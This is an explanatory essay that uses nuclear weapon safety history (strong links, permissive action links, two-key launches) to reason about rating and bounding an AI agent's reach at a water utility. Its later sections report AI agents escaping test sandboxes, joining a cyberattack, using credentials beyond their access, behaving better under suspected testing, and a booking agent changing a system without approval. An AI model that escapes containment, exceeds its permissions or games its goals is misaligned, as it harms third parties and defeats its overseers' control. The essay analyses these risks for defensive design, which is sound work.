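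However, the two parts must heat up together. In the first generation of these devices, the capacitor was not always next to the strong link, and a local hot spot could damage the strong link first. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a very severe environment "is not necessarily the most hazardous". A fire that engulfs the whole weapon may be safer than a smaller one that heats the strong link first.

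### Multiplying the safeguards

An engineer cannot realistically show that a single switch fails less than once in a million accidents. The designers use several, each with a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and multiply. Wolfgang works through an accident in which a vehicle carrying a weapon brings down a power line and then catches fire:

| Situation | Ordinary safety switch | Two strong links | Weak link | Probability of failure |
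|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage | Works | Both work | Intact | 1 in 1,000³, or 1 in a billion |
| Power line touches the weapon | Damaged | Both work | Intact | 1 in 1,000², or 1 in a million |
| Power line and a fuel fire | Damaged | Both may eventually fail | Already melted | Within 1 in a million, because the weapon no longer works |

By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. That is a large number of strong links, because workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with tweezers under a microscope. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that the factory had just built its 1,000th strong link for one warhead programme. The figure of 1 in 1,000 must therefore rest partly on understanding how the mechanism works, not only on a count of successful tests.

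Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and the mistake in the hypothetical calculation for Goldsboro was to assume that they did. Suppose that whenever one strong link fails, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the same cause has broken the other. The probability that both fail is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the Walske limit. To reduce that danger, designers usually pair strong links that have different mechanisms and patterns. They would also like to give each its own kind of weak link, but there isn't always room.

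### What engineers still had to foresee

Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety reduced what designers had to predict. They no longer needed to imagine every crash, but they still had to know every route by which energy could get into the exclusion region, and they missed some at first.

The cables to the detonators extended outside the box that contained the strong links. Sandia's engineers realised that an accident might expose these cables and send energy down them, bypassing both switches. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory developed a strong link for the detonator itself, which keeps a small explosive pellet out of line with the main charge until the right signal rotates it into place. Engineers also worried that a high voltage could jump across the open contacts of the original strong links, so they developed a magnetic version that did not depend on contacts.

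The Walske rules covered only explosions that start at one point in the conventional explosive. According to Donnell, there was still no design requirement in 2011 for accidents that set off the explosive at several points at once, although designers had to evaluate the possibility.

The new devices have hardly been tested in real accidents. Weaver dates the most recent US nuclear weapon accident to 1980, and only half the stockpile had the devices in 1990. Confidence in them comes from laboratory tests, computer models and arguments from physics. It also comes from reviewers outside the design teams, who have separate funding and management, according to more recent slides from Sandia National Laboratories. This is better evidence than a clean record alone, but it cannot rule out another overlooked route. Stevens, who spent much of his career on the problem, wrote that the risks "cannot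 be zero and cannot ever be really known".

The older weapons remained in service partly because officials trusted their safety record. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers reviewed the stockpile and could not calculate how unsafe a weapon might be in some accidents. Senior officials decided that, since no weapon had exploded accidentally, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The engineers found this disturbing and identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention.

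### Few parts, simple physics

The nuclear case gives the hazard rule qualified support on the disputed point. Engineers can make a dangerous device safe against many accidents they have not imagined, provided they know what the device needs in order to do harm and can control the few ways of supplying it. They did this by designing a handful of parts so that safety depended on simple properties, such as a melting point or the shape of a mechanism, rather than by making the whole weapon predictable.

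Those parts are also passive, meaning they keep the weapon safe without power and without detecting that anything has gone wrong. A fire may destroy an alarm before it can detect the fire and shut off a circuit, but a capacitor that melts in the heat keeps the weapon safe without an alarm. A mechanical stop that prevents a chlorine valve from opening too far has the same advantage, because it limits the flow whether the bad command came from a worn sensor, a software error or an attacker.

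The support is limited because none of the 32 accidents involved an intelligent attempt to get past the safeguards. A fire does not look for a gap in the barrier, and a falling bomb does not send a different signal after the first one fails. The odds of 1 in 17 million apply to signals produced without knowledge of the pattern, whereas someone who has the pattern and a way to send it would almost certainly succeed. A capable AI agent is more like that person than like a fire, since it can read the documentation for a safeguard and try another route when one is blocked.

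In 1961, Stevens noticed that protecting weapons against accidents was different from protecting them against deliberate misuse. Military manuals and training courses described the weapons' circuits in great detail, which did not affect a weapon's safety in a crash but could help someone who wanted to set one off. Sandia treated deliberate misuse as a separate problem and gave it to different engineers, who built different hardware.

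## How nuclear weapons were locked against unauthorised use

Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO airfields in Germany and Turkey where fighter-bombers stood on the runways with working nuclear weapons attached and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told an inspector that he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

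NATO kept American nuclear weapons in Europe because it could not match the Soviet army there and planned to make up the difference with them. Only the US president could authorise their use, but a pilot could drop one without that authorisation. Better training would only have made an unauthorised attack more likely to succeed.

According to the National Security Archive, John F. Kennedy wondered whether American control of the nuclear weapons sent to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks.

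The worry extended beyond allied pilots to at least one American commander. General Thomas Power commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles until 1964, and a general who served under him later admitted having doubted Power's stability. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has spent years piecing together how the locks work from public documents, includes the remark in his slides *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004).

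### Memorandum 160

Engineers at Los Alamos and Sandia were already designing a coded switch inside a weapon that would block arming until someone entered the right number. They first called it a prohibited action link and later a permissive action link, or PAL.

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent him five options for fitting the devices to weapons in Europe. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate take-off, and would take until June 1963. The most expensive, at $23.4 million, covered every weapon the United States had assigned to NATO forces in Europe, including those in American hands, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the most expensive option on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

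Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, each harder than the one before:

1. stopping a lone soldier who had become psychotic
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
3. stopping American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
4. making the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone soldier and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully achieve the fourth aim. That would require a weapon to destroy itself if somebody tried to get around the lock, and nobody had yet developed such a mechanism.

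The equipment was fairly crude. Larger missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On some bombs, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug the bomb needed to work. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to fire near the front line, was too small for any of these protections.

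Wiesner also left open whether a distant headquarters or the American officer guarding the weapon would hold the numbers. He presented this as an advantage, because giving the officer the number would make the weapon as ready to use as an unlocked one. But it would also restore most of the danger. How much control a lock provided therefore depended on an administrative decision that officials could reverse at any time.

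The Cuban missile crisis began four months later, when the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. The order was similar to Agnew's advice to the sentry, but on a larger scale. In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, as the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records.

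### From combination locks to microprocessors

Later PALs had longer codes and did more than open and close. Public accounts differ on some details, such as whether the first electromechanical models took four digits or five, but they broadly agree on this sequence:

| Type | Usual code | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 or 4 digits | Soldiers dialled a combination by hand |
| Category A | 4 digits | Crews plugged a portable device into a missile warhead |
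| Category B | 4 digits | Aircrew could enter the code from some cockpits, and staff could relock the bomb or change its code |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes locked the device |
| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes could unlock groups of weapons, run a training exercise or disable a weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Electronics replaced much of the older mechanism, and too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |

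The limit on wrong codes matters more than the extra digits. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would open it within 28 hours. Some four-digit locks allowed the code to be split between two people, but either of them could have tried all 100 possibilities for the other two digits in 17 minutes. If a six-digit lock allows ten attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, however much time is available. With 12 digits, the chance is 1 in 100 billion. The actual limit is not public.

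A limit on attempts also lets an enemy or a careless crew disable a weapon. Weapons with the later devices must return to the factory to be rebuilt once they disable themselves.

### What outsiders know about the design

The detailed designs of PALs are secret. Bellovin has never held a security clearance, and ended the slides by admitting to knowing nothing definite about how they work. Some of the principles below come from documents or from people involved in the programme, while others are Bellovin's inferences from published research on safety devices.

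There is good evidence that early designers looked for a circuit that every detonation had to use. A memo by Agnew from January 1961 describes a small decoder buried inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. Until the decoder received the right signal, a switch would interrupt the circuits that arm the weapon, so the electrical unit that fires the detonators could not charge. One older bomb had 92 detonators. Blocking them individually would have required 92 switches, and the bomb would still have been charged. A single switch earlier in the circuit blocked all the detonators and also prevented charging. Bellovin advises designers of computer security to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it.

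The second principle, that a thief should not be able to learn the code by taking the device apart, is an inference. An ordinary combination lock fails this test because its wheels are cut to fit the combination. Bellovin suggests that a modern PAL might store the detonation instructions in encrypted form, with the arming code as the key, so that a thief would find only scrambled data. In one popular version of this idea, the device encrypts the timing of the explosive charges. Bellovin has found no published evidence for that version, and points out that many modern weapons have only two detonation points and so little timing to hide. Bellovin also guesses that early devices used rotors, like those in wartime cipher machines, to connect the right wires. The positions of the wires would then reveal the secret, so security would depend on keeping people out of the casing.

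Engineers did try to make the locks hard to bypass. The first PALs were attached to a weapon's wiring, and a skilled person could run a wire around them. Some carried false markings to confuse anyone without the manual. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory pursued Wiesner's fourth aim by designing the weapon so that an attempt to bypass the lock would ruin the weapon, instead of making the lock stronger. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and Categories D and F used the approach. By the 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code, though outsiders have no way to check this.

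A PAL may well use some of the same hardware as the strong links that protect against accidents, and Bellovin reports several hints that it does. Unlike a strong link's signal, a PAL code has to stay secret.

### The order, the proof and the unlocking code

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes authenticating codes, which show that the person giving an order is entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles or warheads. News stories about a president's "nuclear codes" tend to confuse these with each other and with the order itself.

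| | What it establishes | American example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | What the crew should do | The president's choice of targets and timing | There is nothing to carry out |
| Proof | That the order is genuine | Codes on the president's card and in the crews' safes | The crew must not obey, but might still be able to launch |
| Unlocking code | That the weapon or missile will respond | A PAL code, or a launch code for a missile | The crew cannot carry out even a genuine order |

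To order an attack, an American president would choose from a list of options in a briefcase that a military aide carries. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre would read out a challenge, and the president would give the matching response from a laminated card. The command centre would then send the crews a coded message of about 150 characters. According to Lewis and Tertrais, it contains the plan, the timing, evidence that the order is genuine and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews would compare part of the message with sealed codes in their safes before acting.

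Someone who obtained the president's card of codes might be able to impersonate the president, but could not arm a bomb with it. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaners in a suit, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's with his clothes after he was shot in 1981. Codes also expire. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a missile crew from Minot, North Dakota, fell asleep while guarding a container of launch codes. The container stayed locked, and the codes inside had already been replaced.

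The code that unlocks a missile for launch is usually separate from the warhead's PAL code. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that technicians unlock the PALs before they fit warheads to land-based or submarine-launched missiles. The PAL protects a warhead in storage and in transit. After that, launch codes prevent the crew from firing the missile without authorisation.

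At the water utility, the agent's dosing credential works like an unlocking code. If the agent holds the credential permanently, the utility can require it to wait for the supervisor's order, and perhaps for proof that the order is genuine, but the agent could still change the dose without either.

### Two people, two keys

Nuclear forces also divide the ability to act between people. Lewis and Tertrais describe three arrangements called the two-person rule. Two people may each have to perform part of the action, such as entering half of a code. One person may act while another, perhaps reporting to a different superior, checks that the order is valid. Or warheads and launchers may have separate chains of command. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the first kind being used to arm a warhead, where people must enter two different codes at nearly the same time.

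In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn two keys within a few seconds of each other. The designers put the locks several metres apart so that one person could not turn both keys in time. In *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2025) repeats a story that launch officers kept finding the same way around this. An officer could fasten a spoon to one key, tie a string to the spoon, and pull the string while turning the other key. Bellovin had read this rather than seen it, but the trick is plausible, so two keys turning together may not mean that two people agreed to turn them.

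A second launch centre makes the trick much less useful, because two officers there, some distance away, must normally also turn their keys before a missile will launch. But all of the officers receive the same message, so a convincing forgery could deceive them all, however many keys were required.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the central difficulty its usual name, the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. This sets engineers against commanders, because anything that can block an unauthorised detonation can also malfunction and block an authorised one. In the late 1950s the Army objected on these grounds even to safety switches that would keep a missile warhead from arming before it had flown.

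The number of launch centres that must agree shows the trade-off in figures. Ten officers in five centres control a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and Blair and colleagues describe each centre's key turn as a vote. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting to launch without a genuine order, and that each centre has a 1 in 10 chance of being out of action when a genuine order arrives. If crews and centres fail independently, the results are:

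| Votes needed | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 120 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 41 in 100 |

The American rule requires votes from two launch centres. Requiring a second vote makes an unauthorised launch 500 times less likely, and most commanders could probably accept the higher failure rate that comes with it. The military worried that an attack might destroy four of the centres, and Lewis and Tertrais note that in some circumstances two officers in a single centre could launch all 50 missiles. That exception returns the squadron to the one-vote rule in the top row of the table during wartime, when a mistaken launch may be most likely.

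Locks have a similar effect, but a missing code can disable far more weapons than mechanical breakdown. If each weapon has three locks and each lock jams once in 1,000 uses, about 3 weapons in 1,000 will fail. But if only headquarters holds the code and an attack destroys headquarters, every weapon fails at once. Wiesner had warned Kennedy that the weapons would not work if the code did not arrive, and called this a problem of communication and management.

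### Late locks and the string of zeros

The armed forces opposed PALs for years. They feared that the devices would make weapons unreliable, and they resented the suggestion that American officers could not be trusted. According to Bellovin, many senior generals also thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took the order as an insult, although it was aimed mainly at allied governments and at Soviet troops who might overrun a base. The generals came to support the locks because they could then station weapons nearer the front line without giving the Soviet army a usable bomb if it broke through. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also led the generals to keep more weapons in places where somebody might seize them.

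PALs were deployed slowly outside the first programme and incompletely within it. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were fighting, the US defence secretary discovered that many of the smaller American weapons in the region had no PALs. Some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the remaining PALs took two more years. As late as 1981, about half of the PALs in use were still mechanical combination locks.

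In August 1963 officials postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States, until they had seen a feasibility study (US Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The launch centres had a panel on which a crew could set an eight-digit code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, said that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

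The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition instructs crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", though that phrase might not cover a launch. The launch checklist is stronger evidence, because it has a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a different code first. The checklist in the 1978 edition includes a step for entering an unlocking code. Blair complained that the Air Force had shown Congress the newer panel without mentioning that the equipment had changed.

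The best evidence is the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead. This more or less establishes that, whatever digits were on the panel, for about 15 years the crews had the code that was supposed to restrain them.

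The external code was added because of a staffing plan, not a sudden concern about rogue officers. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, so each crew would be on duty more often. To give them some relief, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. This broke the two-person rule, and the code was meant to compensate. Bellovin's mailing-list post instead credits Blair's warning to Congress, but the 1977 history gives the staffing plan as the purpose. Blair adds that officers had already been sleeping on duty for years and that their superiors ignored it.

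The Navy resisted the locks longest. It argued that nobody was likely to capture a submarine, no foreign troops had custody of its missiles, and messages might not get through. The slowest radio link to a submerged submarine carries about one bit a minute, so a 12-digit code alone would take 40 minutes to send. The Navy relied on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. According to Lewis and Tertrais, American submarines received devices that prevented a launch without an outside code only around 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's memorandum.

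The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes. The military, the KGB and a political officer shared control of the weapons. Unlike a lock, a watcher can notice that an order makes no sense. But watchers can fall asleep, obey a superior or collude, and the Soviet method required a state willing to spy on its officers constantly. Lewis and Tertrais later listed Russia among the countries known to have technical locks.

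### Bad orders and borrowed authority

A PAL does not stop the person entitled to the code. In the United States that person is the president, and the proof that accompanies a president's order to use nuclear weapons shows only who gave it. No official in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully block such an order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017).

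Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, doubts that a bad launch order would be obviously insane. Some people take comfort from the number of officers between the president and the missile who could refuse an obviously insane order, but a president might instead respond far too strongly to a real crisis, or follow the advice of belligerent aides. The officers might then think the order a poor one and still feel bound to carry it out. Wellerstein also found no sign in congressional testimony from 2017 that the military had a formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. The usual defence of the president's sole authority is that an incoming attack leaves no time for a committee, and that an enemy might be less afraid of a country whose leaders had to agree first.

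The launch system can also push a president towards a bad order. Blair (2014) quotes Lee Butler, a retired general who had commanded the American strategic forces, as saying that planners built a system that "powerfully biased" the decision towards launching before enemy warheads arrived. That bias would have remained even if every code in the system had worked perfectly.

From 1957 to 1968, American presidents authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision or cut off communication. From 1965 until 1992, the commander of North American air defence had a narrower permission. It covered only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters, and the commander could use them only after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders.

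Giving a commander advance authority to use nuclear weapons weakens the lock, because the commander also needs the code. If the code is kept in Washington, the commander can't act when no orders come from there. Somebody must therefore give the commander the code beforehand, and the lock then no longer restrains the commander or anyone with access to the commander's safe.

Blair and colleagues describe a similar problem in wartime. The locks are strongest in peacetime, when hardly anyone wants to use the weapons, but a president may loosen them once a war has begun. A president who orders a small nuclear strike can release codes that unlock only certain missiles. But if the president is about to board a helicopter and may lose contact, there is a reason to release codes for follow-up strikes too, or even the universal code that unlocks every missile. Crews and commanders could then launch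 far more than the president intended, without further permission. If the president changed course, technicians would need about a day to replace the codes at a missile base, and some submarines might not reach port for weeks.

### Reading the record

Weaver notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated without authorisation. This record is weak evidence that the locks worked, because American weapons also had no unauthorised detonations when locks were absent or ineffective. There were none in the 17 years before Kennedy's memorandum, among Minuteman crews who had the code in front of them, or on submarines before 1997.

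Nobody has reported a serious attempt to set off a locked weapon without permission, either. Such attempts would be the trials, *n*, in the rule of three, and with *n* at zero, 3/*n* gives no upper limit on how often the locks would fail.

Lapses in the rules around the weapons have been common. Blair cites a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They ranged from broken handling equipment to intentional violations of safety rules, so most are weak evidence about unauthorised use. Some older episodes came closer to a launch. The Air Force's own 1962 Minuteman manual describes an alarm which meant that about half the conditions for a launch were already in place and that one more error or fault could start a countdown. Blair, a fierce critic of the Air Force, reports that crews sometimes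 responded to false signs of a launch by parking a truck on top of the silo, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

The case for the locks therefore has to rest on what people could do with the equipment, which an engineer can check without waiting for somebody to attempt an unauthorised launch. Before 1977, the officers in the launch centres had everything they needed to launch except permission. Afterwards they also needed a code that was not kept in the building. This reduced what a disobedient crew could do, without relying on any judgment about the crew's loyalty or training.

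Ukraine provides a partial test of whether such locks can hold against a government. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was left in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system. Ukraine had custody of the weapons but could not launch them, and in 1994 it agreed to give them up. Some analysts thought its engineers could eventually have replaced the controls. A lock may only delay an owner with that much skill and time, though in this case the delay was long enough for diplomats to reach a deal.

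The approach worked as well as it did because the designers had drawn the circuits themselves and so could identify a path that every detonation had to use. At the water utility, the agent could stop the chlorine through a path that nobody had designed, which ran from a maintenance schedule through a work order to the pump.

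## Can an agent's reach be known and bounded?

Any model that manages the maintenance schedule can stop the chlorine pump by opening a work order, but a more capable model is more likely to discover this. A weaker model might open a work order, receive a notice that the pump has stopped, and carry on scheduling. A more capable one might realize that the work order stopped the pump, and open another whenever stopping the pump would help it finish a task.

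A model's reach can depend on its competence, which is a serious problem for the hazard rule. Supporters like the rule because they can assess danger without knowing how good the model is, and they assume that replacing one model with another leaves the hazard unchanged. Replacing the model doesn't change how dangerous a given pump is, but a better model may be able to reach more pumps, files and accounts. The owner would then have to measure competence to apply the rule, even though the rule seemed to make that unnecessary.

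### Skill widens reach

By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An owner who gave such a model a short list of permissions would know what it was allowed to access, but not what else it could reach by exploiting such flaws.

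Testing the model more thoroughly would help only up to a point. METR's tests could not put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 can do, so they could not put one on what it can reach either.

### The escapes of 2026

Companies usually test unreleased models in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems and the internet. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped one, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, moved to shut it down and paused training for two weeks. In August it announced stronger security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

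A smaller incident of the same kind followed about a month later, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. Its task was to search for information, not to attack anything. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch also failed.

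By then OpenAI had disclosed dozens of other cases in which agents being tested took unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI may not have found them all. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

These incidents don't give a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many agents stayed within the access they were given. But agents did exceed their access at a company with strong reasons to prevent it, and did so again after it had tightened its controls. OpenAI blamed the September incident on a gap in its network restrictions, so a supporter of the hazard rule can argue that the sandbox was faulty and a much weaker model might have got through. That is possible, but a company often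 learns about a gap only when something finds it, and better models find more gaps.

### Able and inclined

Anthropic has measured how readily its models take such opportunities by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) dates from June, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, did so in 3.1 per cent.

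Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. In Anthropic's test, it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes both its greater skill and its lower tendency to stray. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily stray more often, although Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested and may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

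The improvement reduces risk more than it reduces hazard, because somebody who took control of Mythos 5.2 could use all its skill. Anthropic's release policy reflects that possibility. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

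Even 3.1 per cent can add up during a long job. Suppose an agent comes across a series of openings like those in the weakened sandbox and takes each one with that probability, independently of the others. After 22 openings it has about an even chance of having taken at least one, because

0.969²² ≈ 0.5.

At Mythos 5's rate, the chance exceeds one half at the second opening. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox.

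### Steps that look harmless

During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Reading a file usually does little damage, but a file can contain a password, which may let an agent do much more damage next.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose the water plant's control system rejects any dose change of more than 5 per cent. Fifteen increases of 5 per cent would still double the dose (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), and at one every five minutes they would take a little over an hour. A limit on the dose itself prevents this, however small the steps are.

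Combinations of different permissions are harder to deal with. The utility might let its agent postpone the calibration of a chlorine sensor, adjust an alarm that goes off too often, and write the operators' daily summary. Each of these looks like office work, but together they could leave the plant with a drifting sensor, a silent alarm and a summary that reports nothing unusual. This could happen without an attack if the agent made three decisions in the same month that each looked sensible.

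An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in all. Reviewers could check all the pairs, but there are too many combinations to check them all.

### Reach through people and other software

An agent that can only give advice still affects whatever its readers control. If the operators set the chlorine dose from the agent's summary every morning, a wrong summary can cause a wrong dose. The extent of this reach depends on how much the operators check for themselves, which a list of the agent's permissions would not show.

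Other companies' software extends an agent's reach. Suppose a water utility's agent reports how much chlorine is left in the tank, and a supplier's agent uses the report to decide what to deliver. A mistaken report could lead the supplier's agent to send a more concentrated chemical, which would make every later dosing error worse. The utility could inspect its own agent but not the supplier's.

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent arrangements into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. They warn that some failures arise between agents, beyond any single organisation's control, and that a group of agents may acquire abilities that none of its members has. An owner could therefore assess its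 agent correctly and still underestimate what the agent can help to cause.

Access that seems too ordinary to assess can still have consequences. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described a gym-booking agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list. The agent had also changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. ASD calls this specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

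ASD advises both individuals and organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so this advice would not have prevented the incident unless the user had also followed ASD's recommendation to have a person approve the agent's actions. The harm was small, but millions of other people give their assistants the same kind of access.

### Rating the hazard

An owner who cannot list everything an agent might do can still rate the worst it could credibly do. Starting from the harm is easier than starting from the permissions. The utility has thousands of possible sequences of actions to consider, but only a few pieces of equipment that could hurt anyone. For each piece, reviewers can work backwards to what the agent would need in order to affect it.

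A combination of permissions is credible if somebody can describe every step. The steps may use permissions the agent has, known connections to other systems or people, and the kinds of flaw that models of similar skill have exploited. The rating has to account for the model's skill, and this definition does so. Before July 2026, a reviewer might have dismissed an escape from OpenAI's sandbox as too unlikely to consider. The utility therefore has to repeat the rating when it changes the model, as well as when it changes the plant.

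Reviewers can then score the worst credible combination on five factors. IMDA's list of impact factors omits two of them, speed and ease of spread.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for each person harmed | Inconvenience | Minor illness or modest loss | Serious injury or ruinous loss | Death |
| Reversibility | People can undo it in minutes | They can undo it in days, at some cost | They can only limit the damage | They can do neither |
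| Speed, compared with how soon people would notice | Weeks to stop it | Days | Hours | No time |
| People affected | A handful | Up to 50 | Up to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Ease of spread | Stays in one system | Reaches the owner's other systems | Reaches other organisations | Copies itself or passes to later systems |

Adding up the scores could rank a mistaken email above a death. An email sent by mistake to 20,000 customers might score 0, 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 11, while an electric shock that kills one maintenance worker would score 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 9. Multiplying would be worse, because the zero for spread would reduce the fatal shock's score to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar objection to models of catastrophic risk that multiply capability, autonomy and access together, since different kinds of disaster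 depend on these factors in different ways.

A better method starts with severity and lets the other factors raise it. The hazard class equals the severity score, plus one if two or three of the other factors score at least 2, or plus two if all four do. The email is then in class 2 and the electric shock in class 4. An owner could set the ceilings as follows:

| Class | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|
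| 0 or 1 | The agent acts alone, and people read its logs from time to time |
| 2 | The agent acts alone within limits it cannot change, with regular checks |
| 3 | A person approves each action that could contribute to the harm |
| 4 or 5 | The agent only makes proposals, and people carry them out using equipment or credentials it cannot reach |

A scale based on harm to each person can miss very large losses, so these need a separate rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers a threshold which, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Anything that could exceed either figure should go into at least class 4.

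### The water utility's ratings

Suppose the utility serves 20,000 people. Its possible agents would score roughly like this:

| Job | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | People | Spread | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting schedules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drafting schedules when a work order can stop the chlorine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Changing the dose between two mechanical stops | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
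| Changing the dose without limit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Reversibility scores 2 for the last three jobs because the utility cannot recall the water but can warn people not to drink it. The results mostly agree with the earlier calculations of expected loss.

The two scheduling agents have identical permissions. One is three classes higher only because a contractor connected work orders to the pump. The utility could bring it back down by removing the connection, which would cost less than assigning an operator to approve every schedule. But the rating depends on what reviewers know, so if nobody knows about the connection, they will put the dangerous agent in class 1.

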